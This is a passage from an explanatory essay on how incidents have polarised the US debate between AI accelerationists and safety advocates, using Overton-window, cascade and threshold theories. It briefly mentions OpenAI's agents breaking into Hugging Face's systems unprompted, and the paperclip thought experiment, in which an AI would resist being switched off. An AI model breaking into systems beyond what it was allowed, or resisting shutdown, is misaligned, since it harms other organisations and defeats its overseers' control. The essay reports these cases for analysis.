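# Accelerationists and safety advocates: how incidents have polarised the AI debate and changed which views are acceptable

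## Who are the accelerationists and the safety advocates, and what makes a view acceptable?

Two camps dominate the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no new regulation. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that its development needs constraints. Some of them want testing rules, while others want a ban. Few people outside the field followed this argument before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, a series of public incidents has changed what politicians, researchers and executives can say about AI without losing standing. These incidents range from the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 to a break-in by OpenAI's software agents at the company Hugging Face in 2026.

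### The safety advocates

Worry about AI catastrophe predates the systems that now prompt it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field of AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement: an AI good enough at programming could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and the process might exceed anyone's ability to check it. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known thought experiment, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, it would have reason to turn all available material, including people, into paperclips, and to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could then make no more. The danger comes from giving great ability to a system whose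 goals differ from its makers' goals, and researchers call the work of matching the two sets of goals "alignment". Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that some researchers think machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder. Such a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from goals that engineers write down line by line, and nobody can simply read off its goals.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, gave these ideas money and recruits. AI is only one of its causes, and Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare its work on AI safety with its work on neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community around AI grew. Students met the ideas in reading groups, online forums and career advice, then took jobs in technology companies,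 universities and policy organisations, and kept reading the same forums. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed a grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund, which put large sums into such projects before the FTX exchange went bankrupt. The common origin allowed opponents to present many separate warnings as the output of one network.

That became harder in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took up the warnings. Both are computer scientists who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and neither owed his career to effective altruism. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has spent years calling such fears overblown.

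### The accelerationists

Accelerationism in its present form is much younger. The earliest known mention of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is in a newsletter that four writers published under pseudonyms in May 2022. The name is a response to effective altruism. In July, two of the four, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

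Their argument starts from thermodynamics. They write that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into disorder. In their account, life is one such arrangement and intelligence is a faster one. They treat capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to the organisations that use them best. They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when the members of a population vary more in fitness. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that no regulator understands a chaotic economy well enough to steer it. They conclude that AI should be left to the market. Jezos and bayeslord add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would count it as progress if intelligence passed from humans to machines.

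The argument has two weaknesses. Fisher's theorem describes inheritance in living populations, and applying it to markets is only an analogy. And even if physics did make a certain future likely, that would not give people a reason to want it. One reader illustrated this in a comment on the post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because a dead body returns useful nutrients to the soil.

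Most accelerationists do not need the physics. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs technology companies, argues from economics in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He reasons that populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source of growth. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create, and everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen also argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war, so slowing it causes deaths that he calls "a form of murder". His case depends mostly on this last step. He counts the deaths that delay would cause but none that AI might cause, which is reasonable only if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. The manifesto does not argue that it is. It lists "existential risk", the risk of human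 extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, among "zombie ideas", along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

Andreessen names Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of the manifesto, but insists that the union of technology and markets is "not anti-human". The two creeds are hard to reconcile on that point, though they agree almost entirely on policy. They also had early access to power. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and was due to host him at a forum on AI eight days after the manifesto appeared. By 2026 the camp's best-known members also included David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who from the news agency AFP, reports two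 of the camp's recurring accusations: that the safety advocates are a well-financed doomsday "cult", and that they are a front for companies that want regulation in order to crush smaller rivals. The second is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the established companies it should restrain.

### The critics who belong to neither camp

Present-harms critics hold that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and lost work. Prominent examples are Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Timnit Gebru, a former Google research scientist. Many others are academics, and Axios reported in 2023 that they dismissed both camps as "AI hype". They dispute the two camps' shared belief that AI is immensely powerful and will decide the fate of civilisation. They often want regulation, as safety advocates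 do, but they agree with accelerationists that the talk of doom is inflated. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023) therefore counted "at least three extremes", and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes a range of competing voices.

### A ladder of policies

Someone's camp is a poor guide to what they want a government to do. The main proposals can be ranked in seven levels, from the loosest to the strictest.

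1. No new rules. In June 2023 Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".
2. Liability. Companies release what they like, and courts make them pay for harm afterwards. Sacks wants product liability to discipline the industry and opposes a system of government approval, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported.
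3. Transparency. Developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but nobody can stop a release. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supported laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois in 2025 and early 2026.
4. Mandatory testing. Outside examiners test the most powerful models, and the government can block a release that fails. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed this in June 2026. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his model is the agency that certifies aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
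5. Pacing. Companies and governments deliberately control how fast frontier AI, the most capable kind, improves, without stopping it. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to do so; Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the count in the title.
6. Conditional pause. Work on stronger models stops until a date passes or a condition holds. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported an early version, an open letter for a six-month moratorium whose signatories included Elon Musk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts a mandatory temporary pause first among its options.
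7. Permanent ban. Nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* names Yudkowsky and the campaign group Control AI among the minority who take this view. Yudkowsky's own demand is for a halt with no end date, which comes to much the same thing for as long as nobody can show that such a system would be safe.

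The line between the fifth and sixth rungs is blurred, since the AI Futures Project counts a pause as one way of pacing. Others distinguish the two, including the safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. For Eth, pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the car. On that reading, part of the dispute over speed is a misunderstanding. Most signatories of the July letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, but they want to prevent a far larger jump once AI systems do the research themselves.

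The ladder also ranks proposals only by strictness and doesn't show who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to the plan because it would rely on the industry to police itself and because Amodei's company is winning the race.

### Risk estimates and policies are separate questions

How dangerous people think AI is does not determine how high they stand on the ladder. Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, yet Hubinger works for a company that builds frontier models. eNCA's who's who lists Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, under "the doomers", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian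 states might then build powerful AI first.

This need not be inconsistent, because a policy's safety benefit is the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and that can be small even when the probability is high. Someone who puts the probability at 20% under current policy may believe that an American pause would leave it at 20% by handing the lead to a less careful country, and so see no safety benefit in the pause. Someone else may put it at only 2%, believe that mandatory testing would lower it to 1%, and think the rule worth having because everyone's life is at stake. Views on policy also depend on the expected harm from delay, which Andreessen considers very great, and on values. A follower of Jezos could grant that machines will probably replace humanity and still favour acceleration.

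Amodei's answers to the two questions changed at different times. He was warning of serious risks well before 2026, but he supported only transparency laws in 2025, mandatory testing in June 2026 and pacing by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In the terms used above, he thought that *p* − *q* was small in 2023 and large in 2026. He also rejects a single fixed *p*, since the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

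### The Overton window

The Overton window is the usual term for the range of positions on an issue that people can hold in public at a given time without harming their political or professional standing. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s to deal with a fundraising problem. According to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors asked why they should support an organisation that could not pass laws when they could give to politicians who could. Overton replied that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow range of ideas the public will accept, and that a think tank can try to change that range. He called it the window of political possibilities. His colleagues named it after him after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

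Lehman (2009), who was then the center's president, orders the policies on a question from the least government intervention to the most. At any time, a group of neighbouring policies, the window, is acceptable and those on either side are not. Lehman holds that politicians mostly react to the window and that social movements do more to shift it. A politician who supports a policy outside the window is either a rare leader who can move it alone or someone who will face a hard re-election.

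Overton had policies in mind, but writers on AI have extended the term "Overton window" to claims of fact. Lichtenberg applies it to the statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which is a prediction and does not commit the speaker to any policy. A claim can be acceptable even when a policy responding to it is not. For example, a senator may be free to say that the risk is frightening but still suffer politically for proposing a pause.

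Lehman also distinguishes the window's position from its size. Suppose a member of Congress can safely back rungs 1 to 3. If the safe range becomes 3 to 5, the window has moved, and calling for no new rules has become politically risky. If it becomes 1 to 5, the window has widened, and every position that was safe before is still safe. A news report that a senator has called for a pause is evidence only about the upper end of the range, so it fits both cases. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens to people who still oppose any new rules.

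Overton's scheme assumes one public and one unbroken range. If Republican voters punished anything above rung 2 and Democratic voters punished anything below rung 5, there would be two windows, and both groups would punish rungs 3 and 4.

### Three kinds of polarisation

People use "polarisation" for at least three developments that can occur separately. Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question move towards opposite extremes. Partisan sorting means that opinions line up with party or ideology, which can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Affective polarisation means that dislike and distrust of the other camp grow, whether or not the camps' opinions move further apart.

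This example has ten voters, five in each of two parties. Each voter stands on one rung of the ladder and rates the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). At the start, both parties hold the same mix of views. Each of the other rows changes one thing from that starting point.

| | Rungs, party A | Rungs, party B | Average distance from rung 4 | Gap between party averages | Rating of the other party |
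|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 50 |
| Issue polarisation | 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 | 2.4 | 0 | 50 |
| Partisan sorting | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Affective polarisation | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 20 |

Under issue polarisation, the number of voters on the middle rungs (3 to 5) falls from six to two, but a poll that reported only party averages would miss this because both averages stay at 4. Under sorting, the same poll would show a wide new gap between the parties, although no voter has changed an opinion. Two people on the higher rungs have moved from party A to party B, and two on the lower rungs have moved from B to A. In the last row, everyone keeps the same rung and the same party, so a pollster who asked only about AI policy would find no change.

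## How can an incident change which views count as credible?

The views a politician can safely express may change even if nobody's opinion does. A senator who privately fears AI may start saying so because colleagues have, or because a break-in has put the subject on a committee's agenda. Researchers have described several such processes, mostly from studies of oil spills, toxic waste, elections and revolutions. It helps to distinguish them because an incident can change what people pay attention to, what they believe or what they are willing to say, and any of these can change without the others.

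### Attention and timing

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and gives some groups an advantage in the argument over it. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change policy and others don't. The process starts with visible harm that suggests worse to come. Groups that already wanted action present the event as proof that current policy has failed, while groups that benefit from it try to limit what the event seems to prove. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field.

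After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez was wrecked in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups used the spill to demand stricter safeguards. Oil and shipping companies reminded the public of earlier false alarms and advertised their own green credentials, according to Kuran and Sunstein (1999) in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. The environmental groups largely won when Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after more than a decade of deadlock over similar bills.

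Those earlier bills mattered because attention alone does not produce a law. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea of focusing events to the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described three "streams": the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. The streams run mostly independently. A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics gives a proposal a chance, and someone who already has that proposal ready connects it to the problem. The window closes when officials think they have dealt with the matter or attention moves elsewhere.

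On Kingdon's account, an AI incident most helps people who already have a policy proposal drafted. A break-in by AI agents could be used to argue for any of product liability, mandatory testing or a pause. An attack on a technology executive, however, may draw public attention to political violence instead of AI. It may also change how people see peaceful critics, which scholars of protest call the radical flank effect.

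### How a claim gains believers

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, start their account of how an event changes what people believe with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge something more likely when examples come easily to mind. In 1996 about 100 Americans died in collisions between cars and deer. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that if most Americans still consider industrial waste dumps far more dangerous than deer, it is because the news often covers waste dumps and seldom mentions deer.

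An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. One of its two components is the informational cascade, in which people treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein imagine five friends and a waste dump. Ames indicates that he thinks the dump is dangerous. Barr has reservations but accepts the claim because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed it as silly, but accepts it because two people already do. Douglas sees three worried people and joins them without further thought, and Entin concludes that four friends cannot all be wrong. At most one of the five has looked at any evidence. None of them was foolish, since each knew little and other people's opinions are usually worth something. But so little information supports their agreement that a small piece of contrary news may undo it.

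In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or avoid blame. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may express alarm so as not to look "weak on the environment". Some do this before any pressure exists, in case the spill later becomes a scandal, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. Reputational and informational cascades strengthen each other. Listeners can't easily tell feigned alarm from real alarm, so they count both as evidence, and each person who is sincerely convinced adds to the pressure on those who still doubt. The doubters also hear fewer people who agree with them, and some begin to wonder whether they have missed something.

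A striking event usually starts the process, often with help from what Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", people who publicise selected incidents to set off a cascade. They may be activists, officials or companies, and most of them probably believe what they say.

Kuran and Sunstein's main cases are scares they consider exaggerated, such as the one over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a chemical dump. This makes their theory appealing to people who think the public is too easily frightened. In *Availability Cascades*, the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary.

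A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If Ames, in the story of the five friends, had tested the soil and found poison, the other four would have been right, but for reasons just as poor as before. Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can also dampen concern about serious dangers and so lead to deaths. In their example, if global warming is a serious problem but the public treats those who say so as fanatics, people who agree with them may keep quiet, and action comes late. On AI, Lichtenberg argues that the enormous reach of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 does not make that warning more credible than earlier ones that far fewer people saw. Ten engineers who have each read an AI agent's logs provide better evidence than a million people who have read the same post, so it is more useful to judge a warning by how many of the people repeating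 it have evidence of their own.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

The official who feigns alarm misstates a judgment about risk, which Kuran and Sunstein call knowledge falsification. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one, as when officials pretend to approve of relocating residents but privately consider the plan ludicrous. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in a September 1977 study, and he fled 16 months later. The opposition was surprised too. Kuran (1989) reports in *Sparks and prairie fires* that Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were still looking in December 1978 for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Nobody knew how many Iranians disliked the regime because so many had hidden their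 dislike.

Kuran's model puts political positions on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. Each person has a private position *x* and declares a public position *y*. The value of a declaration is

V(*y*) = R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|).

R is the reputational reward, which grows with the share of people who publicly back the same side. N is the reward for honesty, which shrinks as a person's public position moves away from their private one. Kuran told Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing so, and N represents that discomfort. The model leaves out any hope of changing the result, since one person's declaration barely affects it.

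In a simple version of the model, a person has a private position *x* and a public position *y*, each between 0 (for the government) and 1 (for the opposition). The reward for backing a side equals that side's share of support, and the reward for honesty equals 1 − |*x* − *y*|. Someone who expects a share *S* to back the opposition then gets *S* + *x* from joining it and (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) from backing the government, so joining is more rewarding when *S* is greater than 1 − *x*. A person with a private position of 0.8 will speak out once they expect more than 20% of people to do so, while a person at 0.3 will wait for more than 70%. Each new supporter raises *S*, which may lead another person to join, so a minor event can bring down a government that looked unshakeable. Kuran's *Now out of Never* explains the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 in the same way.

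Either AI camp may contain people who hide their views. A White House adviser who privately fears catastrophe may talk only about jobs and China, while a safety researcher who has come to think the fears overblown may not tell colleagues. In Kuran's model, people who support neither side get no reputational reward, so a person at 0.5 declares 0 or 1, and the public sees fewer moderates than there are. Kuran calls this assumption an extreme simplification and defends it by arguing that political parties punish free-thinkers, but whether the AI camps do so too is an empirical question.

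The main difficulty with the theory is that it depends on opinions people hide. After a sudden change in stated views, some people who seem to have held the new view all along may have changed their minds. Researchers can tell the two apart only with anonymous answers collected before the event.

### The spiral of silence

Kuran's theory explains how people's silence about their views can suddenly break, and a related theory by the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann explains how it deepens. She developed it from a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, the two main parties were level in voting intentions, yet expectations about which would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation and constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground. They say less when they think their side is losing and more when they think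 it is winning. This makes the losing side look smaller than it is, which silences more of its members, and the process repeats.

On average, people are slightly more likely to express an opinion when they believe others share it. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between the two. In a group where half the members feel supported, half feel outnumbered, and half of all members speak up, that correlation would mean that 55% of those who feel supported speak, against 45% of those who feel outnumbered. The correlation was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touch their own lives, which would mean 67% against 33% in the same group.

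These averages suggest that a hostile mood on social media will not silence most people who have a view on AI. Silence may be more common inside AI companies, where people work on AI every day and would be speaking to colleagues and friends, although the 0.34 figure was measured in private life, not in offices. A correlation at a single moment also cannot show a spiral, which develops over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, therefore surveyed the same people about unemployment three times, and found that changes in how they perceived the climate of opinion were related to changes in their willingness to speak, as the theory predicts.

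### Ten people deciding whether to speak

Neither theory predicts how many people will speak up after a given incident, and that number can depend on a single person. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. A threshold can be 0, for someone who will act alone, or nearly the size of the group, for someone with a lot to lose.

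Suppose ten employees of an AI company privately think its safety work is inadequate, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak out before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the employee with threshold 0 posts a warning, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the employee with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee would still post the warning, but no one else would speak because they would all be waiting for at least two people.

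The average threshold has gone from 4.5 to 4.6, but a reporter would describe a staff revolt at one company and one disgruntled employee at the other. Granovetter's original example is a crowd of 100 in a public square, with thresholds from 0 to 99, and he imagines a similar contrast between headlines about a riot and a single broken window. He warns that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

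If a share *r* of people has already spoken, the share who will have spoken by the next round is F(*r*), the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. The process stops where F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread, is 12, the process stops at about four people, but if it is 13, practically everyone joins.

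An incident can start such a chain by prompting someone to speak first or by making it easier to speak. At the company where only one employee spoke, news that lowered one employee's threshold from 2 back to 1 would lead all ten to speak. A far more serious incident that affected only people with high thresholds would lead nobody else to speak. The size of the reaction is therefore weak evidence of how serious the incident was or how many people were worried beforehand.

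Real thresholds are hard to measure, and the simple model assumes that everyone sees everyone else and that nobody takes a statement back. The nearest thing to a direct test addresses the related question of how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. In an experiment described in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, Damon Centola and colleagues put 194 people into 10 online groups and had them agree on a name for a person in a picture. A committed minority then pushed for a different name. The minority consistently won once it reached about 25% of a group, and below that level the majority generally held. Pollock, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, notes that activists cite the 25% figure as a rule for whole societies and that this wider reading is disputed. There is good reason to doubt it, since participants did not risk losing a job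 or a friend over the name they chose.

### One report, two readers

So far, people's views have moved in the same direction, if at different speeds. But the same report can also move two reasonable people's views in opposite directions. Suppose an AI company reports that its agents broke into another firm's computers without anyone telling them to. Before the report, Ada and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that AI agents tend to behave dangerously unprompted.

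Ada thinks such a report fairly likely if the claim is true, with a probability of 0.6, and unlikely if it is false, with a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the claim is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Ben suspects publicity. He reasons that a company with truly dangerous agents would fear lawsuits and keep quiet, while a company with harmless ones might exaggerate a minor fault to make its product sound powerful. He therefore gives the report a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.45 if it is false:

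(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.40.

Ada and Ben started with the same estimate, read the same report and calculated correctly, but their estimates now differ by 35 percentage points. If a second, independent report arrives and each interprets it as they did the first, Ada's estimate rises to 90% and Ben's falls to 31%.

Distrust alone would have left Ben at 50%, because he would have thought the report equally likely whether or not the claim was true. To move down, he must believe that the report is more likely if the agents are harmless, which is a much stronger opinion about the company. Kuran and Sunstein describe the reverse case, in which a chemical industry spokesman's assurance that a site is safe makes listeners suspect a cover-up.

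Evidence from a source that both readers trust could bring them closer. Suppose that after the first report, the firm that suffered the break-in publishes its own records. Ben distrusted the AI company, but the victim has no product to advertise, so he and Ada both give the publication of these records a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Ada's belief in the claim then rises to 94% and Ben's to 77%, which shrinks the gap from 35 points to 17.

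Psychologists call it belief polarisation when people who start with different views move further apart after seeing the same evidence. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. The researchers gave 48 students, half for and half against the death penalty, two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both groups said their views had become stronger.

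Later work casts doubt on that last result. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller and colleagues, 1993) found polarisation when students described how their own attitudes had changed, but not when the researchers compared attitudes measured before and after. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reported three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who read evidence against their position generally moved a little towards the view it supported, as did people who already held that view.

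Most people seem to discount unwelcome evidence without treating it as support for their own view. In Ben's case, that would mean staying near 50%, and dropping to 40% is probably the exception. But these experiments mostly used research findings, whose authors had no obvious stake in the answer. Much of the news about AI incidents comes from companies that sell AI, so suspicion like Ben's may be more common in response to that news.

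Researchers disagree about why people assign such different probabilities. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, points to the availability heuristic, cascades and group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk among themselves. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, reply that adopting rules about risk also means endorsing contested visions of how society should work. Better information should bring people closer together if Sunstein is right, but it may not help if Kahan and colleagues are, because someone who accepts that AI agents are dangerous may also be conceding something about government and free enterprise.

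### Predictions for AI incidents

Each mechanism should leave its own traces after an incident, and for each there is a result that would count against it.

| Mechanism | Expected after an incident | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | Coverage and hearings increase, and rival groups fight over what the incident means | The agenda stays as it was |
| Policy window | Proposals drafted earlier advance quickly or not at all | New ideas become law long after attention has faded |
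| Availability cascade | Endorsements multiply without new evidence, and people cite one another | Converts mostly cite evidence they examined themselves |
| Preference falsification | Public statements change much more than anonymous opinions | Both change by the same amount |
| Spiral of silence | The side that seems to be losing speaks less but keeps its private supporters | That side speaks as much as before |
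| Thresholds | Similar incidents produce very different numbers of speakers | The number of speakers follows the seriousness of the incident |
| Diverging interpretations | Trust in the source decides which way people move | Everyone moves the same way, some further than others |

When many people suddenly say that AI is dangerous, it is hard to tell whether they have changed their minds or are voicing opinions they already held. Suppose that before an incident, 40% of a company's staff favoured a pause in an anonymous survey, but only 5% said so openly. Afterwards, 35% say so openly. If 40% still favour a pause in a new anonymous survey, the incident mostly led people to voice existing opinions. If 70% do, many people have changed their minds, though the survey would not show whether they learned something from the incident or only from one another.

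## What did the warnings of 2023 and the OpenAI board crisis do to acceptable opinion?

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while independent experts wrote safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. When the letter reached the press a week later, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio had also signed, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced. The total eventually passed 31,000.

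The drafters of the pause letter tried to bring in critics concerned with AI's present harms. They asked about propaganda and lost jobs before they asked about losing control of civilisation, and their first footnote cites a paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter within days because they thought it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Musk's signature gave people a different reason for suspicion, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March. No major company adopted the pause the letter called for.

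The day after the letter made the news, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a Fox News correspondent asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die if AI development continued.

### A sentence that executives could sign

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the letter. When he left Google in May, he told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. He had also once thought that AI cleverer than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but he had changed his mind. His warning was partly a new opinion and partly an old one that he was finally free to express.

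On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei also signed, but nobody signed for Meta.

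The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern, so that everybody would know it and know that everybody else did too. In terms of Granovetter's thresholds, a joint statement helps people who are each waiting for others to speak, because all the names appear at once. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the risk "further into the overton window". HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* described the result as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it.

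There is some evidence that the concern predated the statement. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Only 17% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, many experts evidently held this concern privately before it became easy to express.

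Officials quickly took up the language. When asked about the statement, Jean-Pierre this time answered seriously, saying that the government had to mitigate AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address and, as ANSA (2023) reported, called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. In November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

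The range of acceptable opinion had widened more than it had shifted. Marc Andreessen published his manifesto against nearly all concerns about AI's risks in October and still received an invitation to the Senate. Officials had accepted a claim about risk, but none of their governments proposed the pause that many people making that claim wanted.

### Early suspicions about the signatories

Critics asked why executives would warn that their own product might kill everyone and then keep building it. One answer was publicity, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful and therefore valuable. Matteo Wong made a similar argument that June in *The Atlantic*, in an article titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". Another was regulatory capture. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, a requirement a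 rich company could meet more easily than a start-up.

Both suspicions had some basis. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act while OpenAI's chief executive toured the world asking for regulation. But neither suspicion explains why Hinton signed after giving up his job at Google, or why more than 100 professors of AI signed. The executives' motives don't affect whether the risk is real, though they are a reason to give an executive's signature less weight than a professor's.

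### Five days in November

Unusually, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of its six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and gave no examples.

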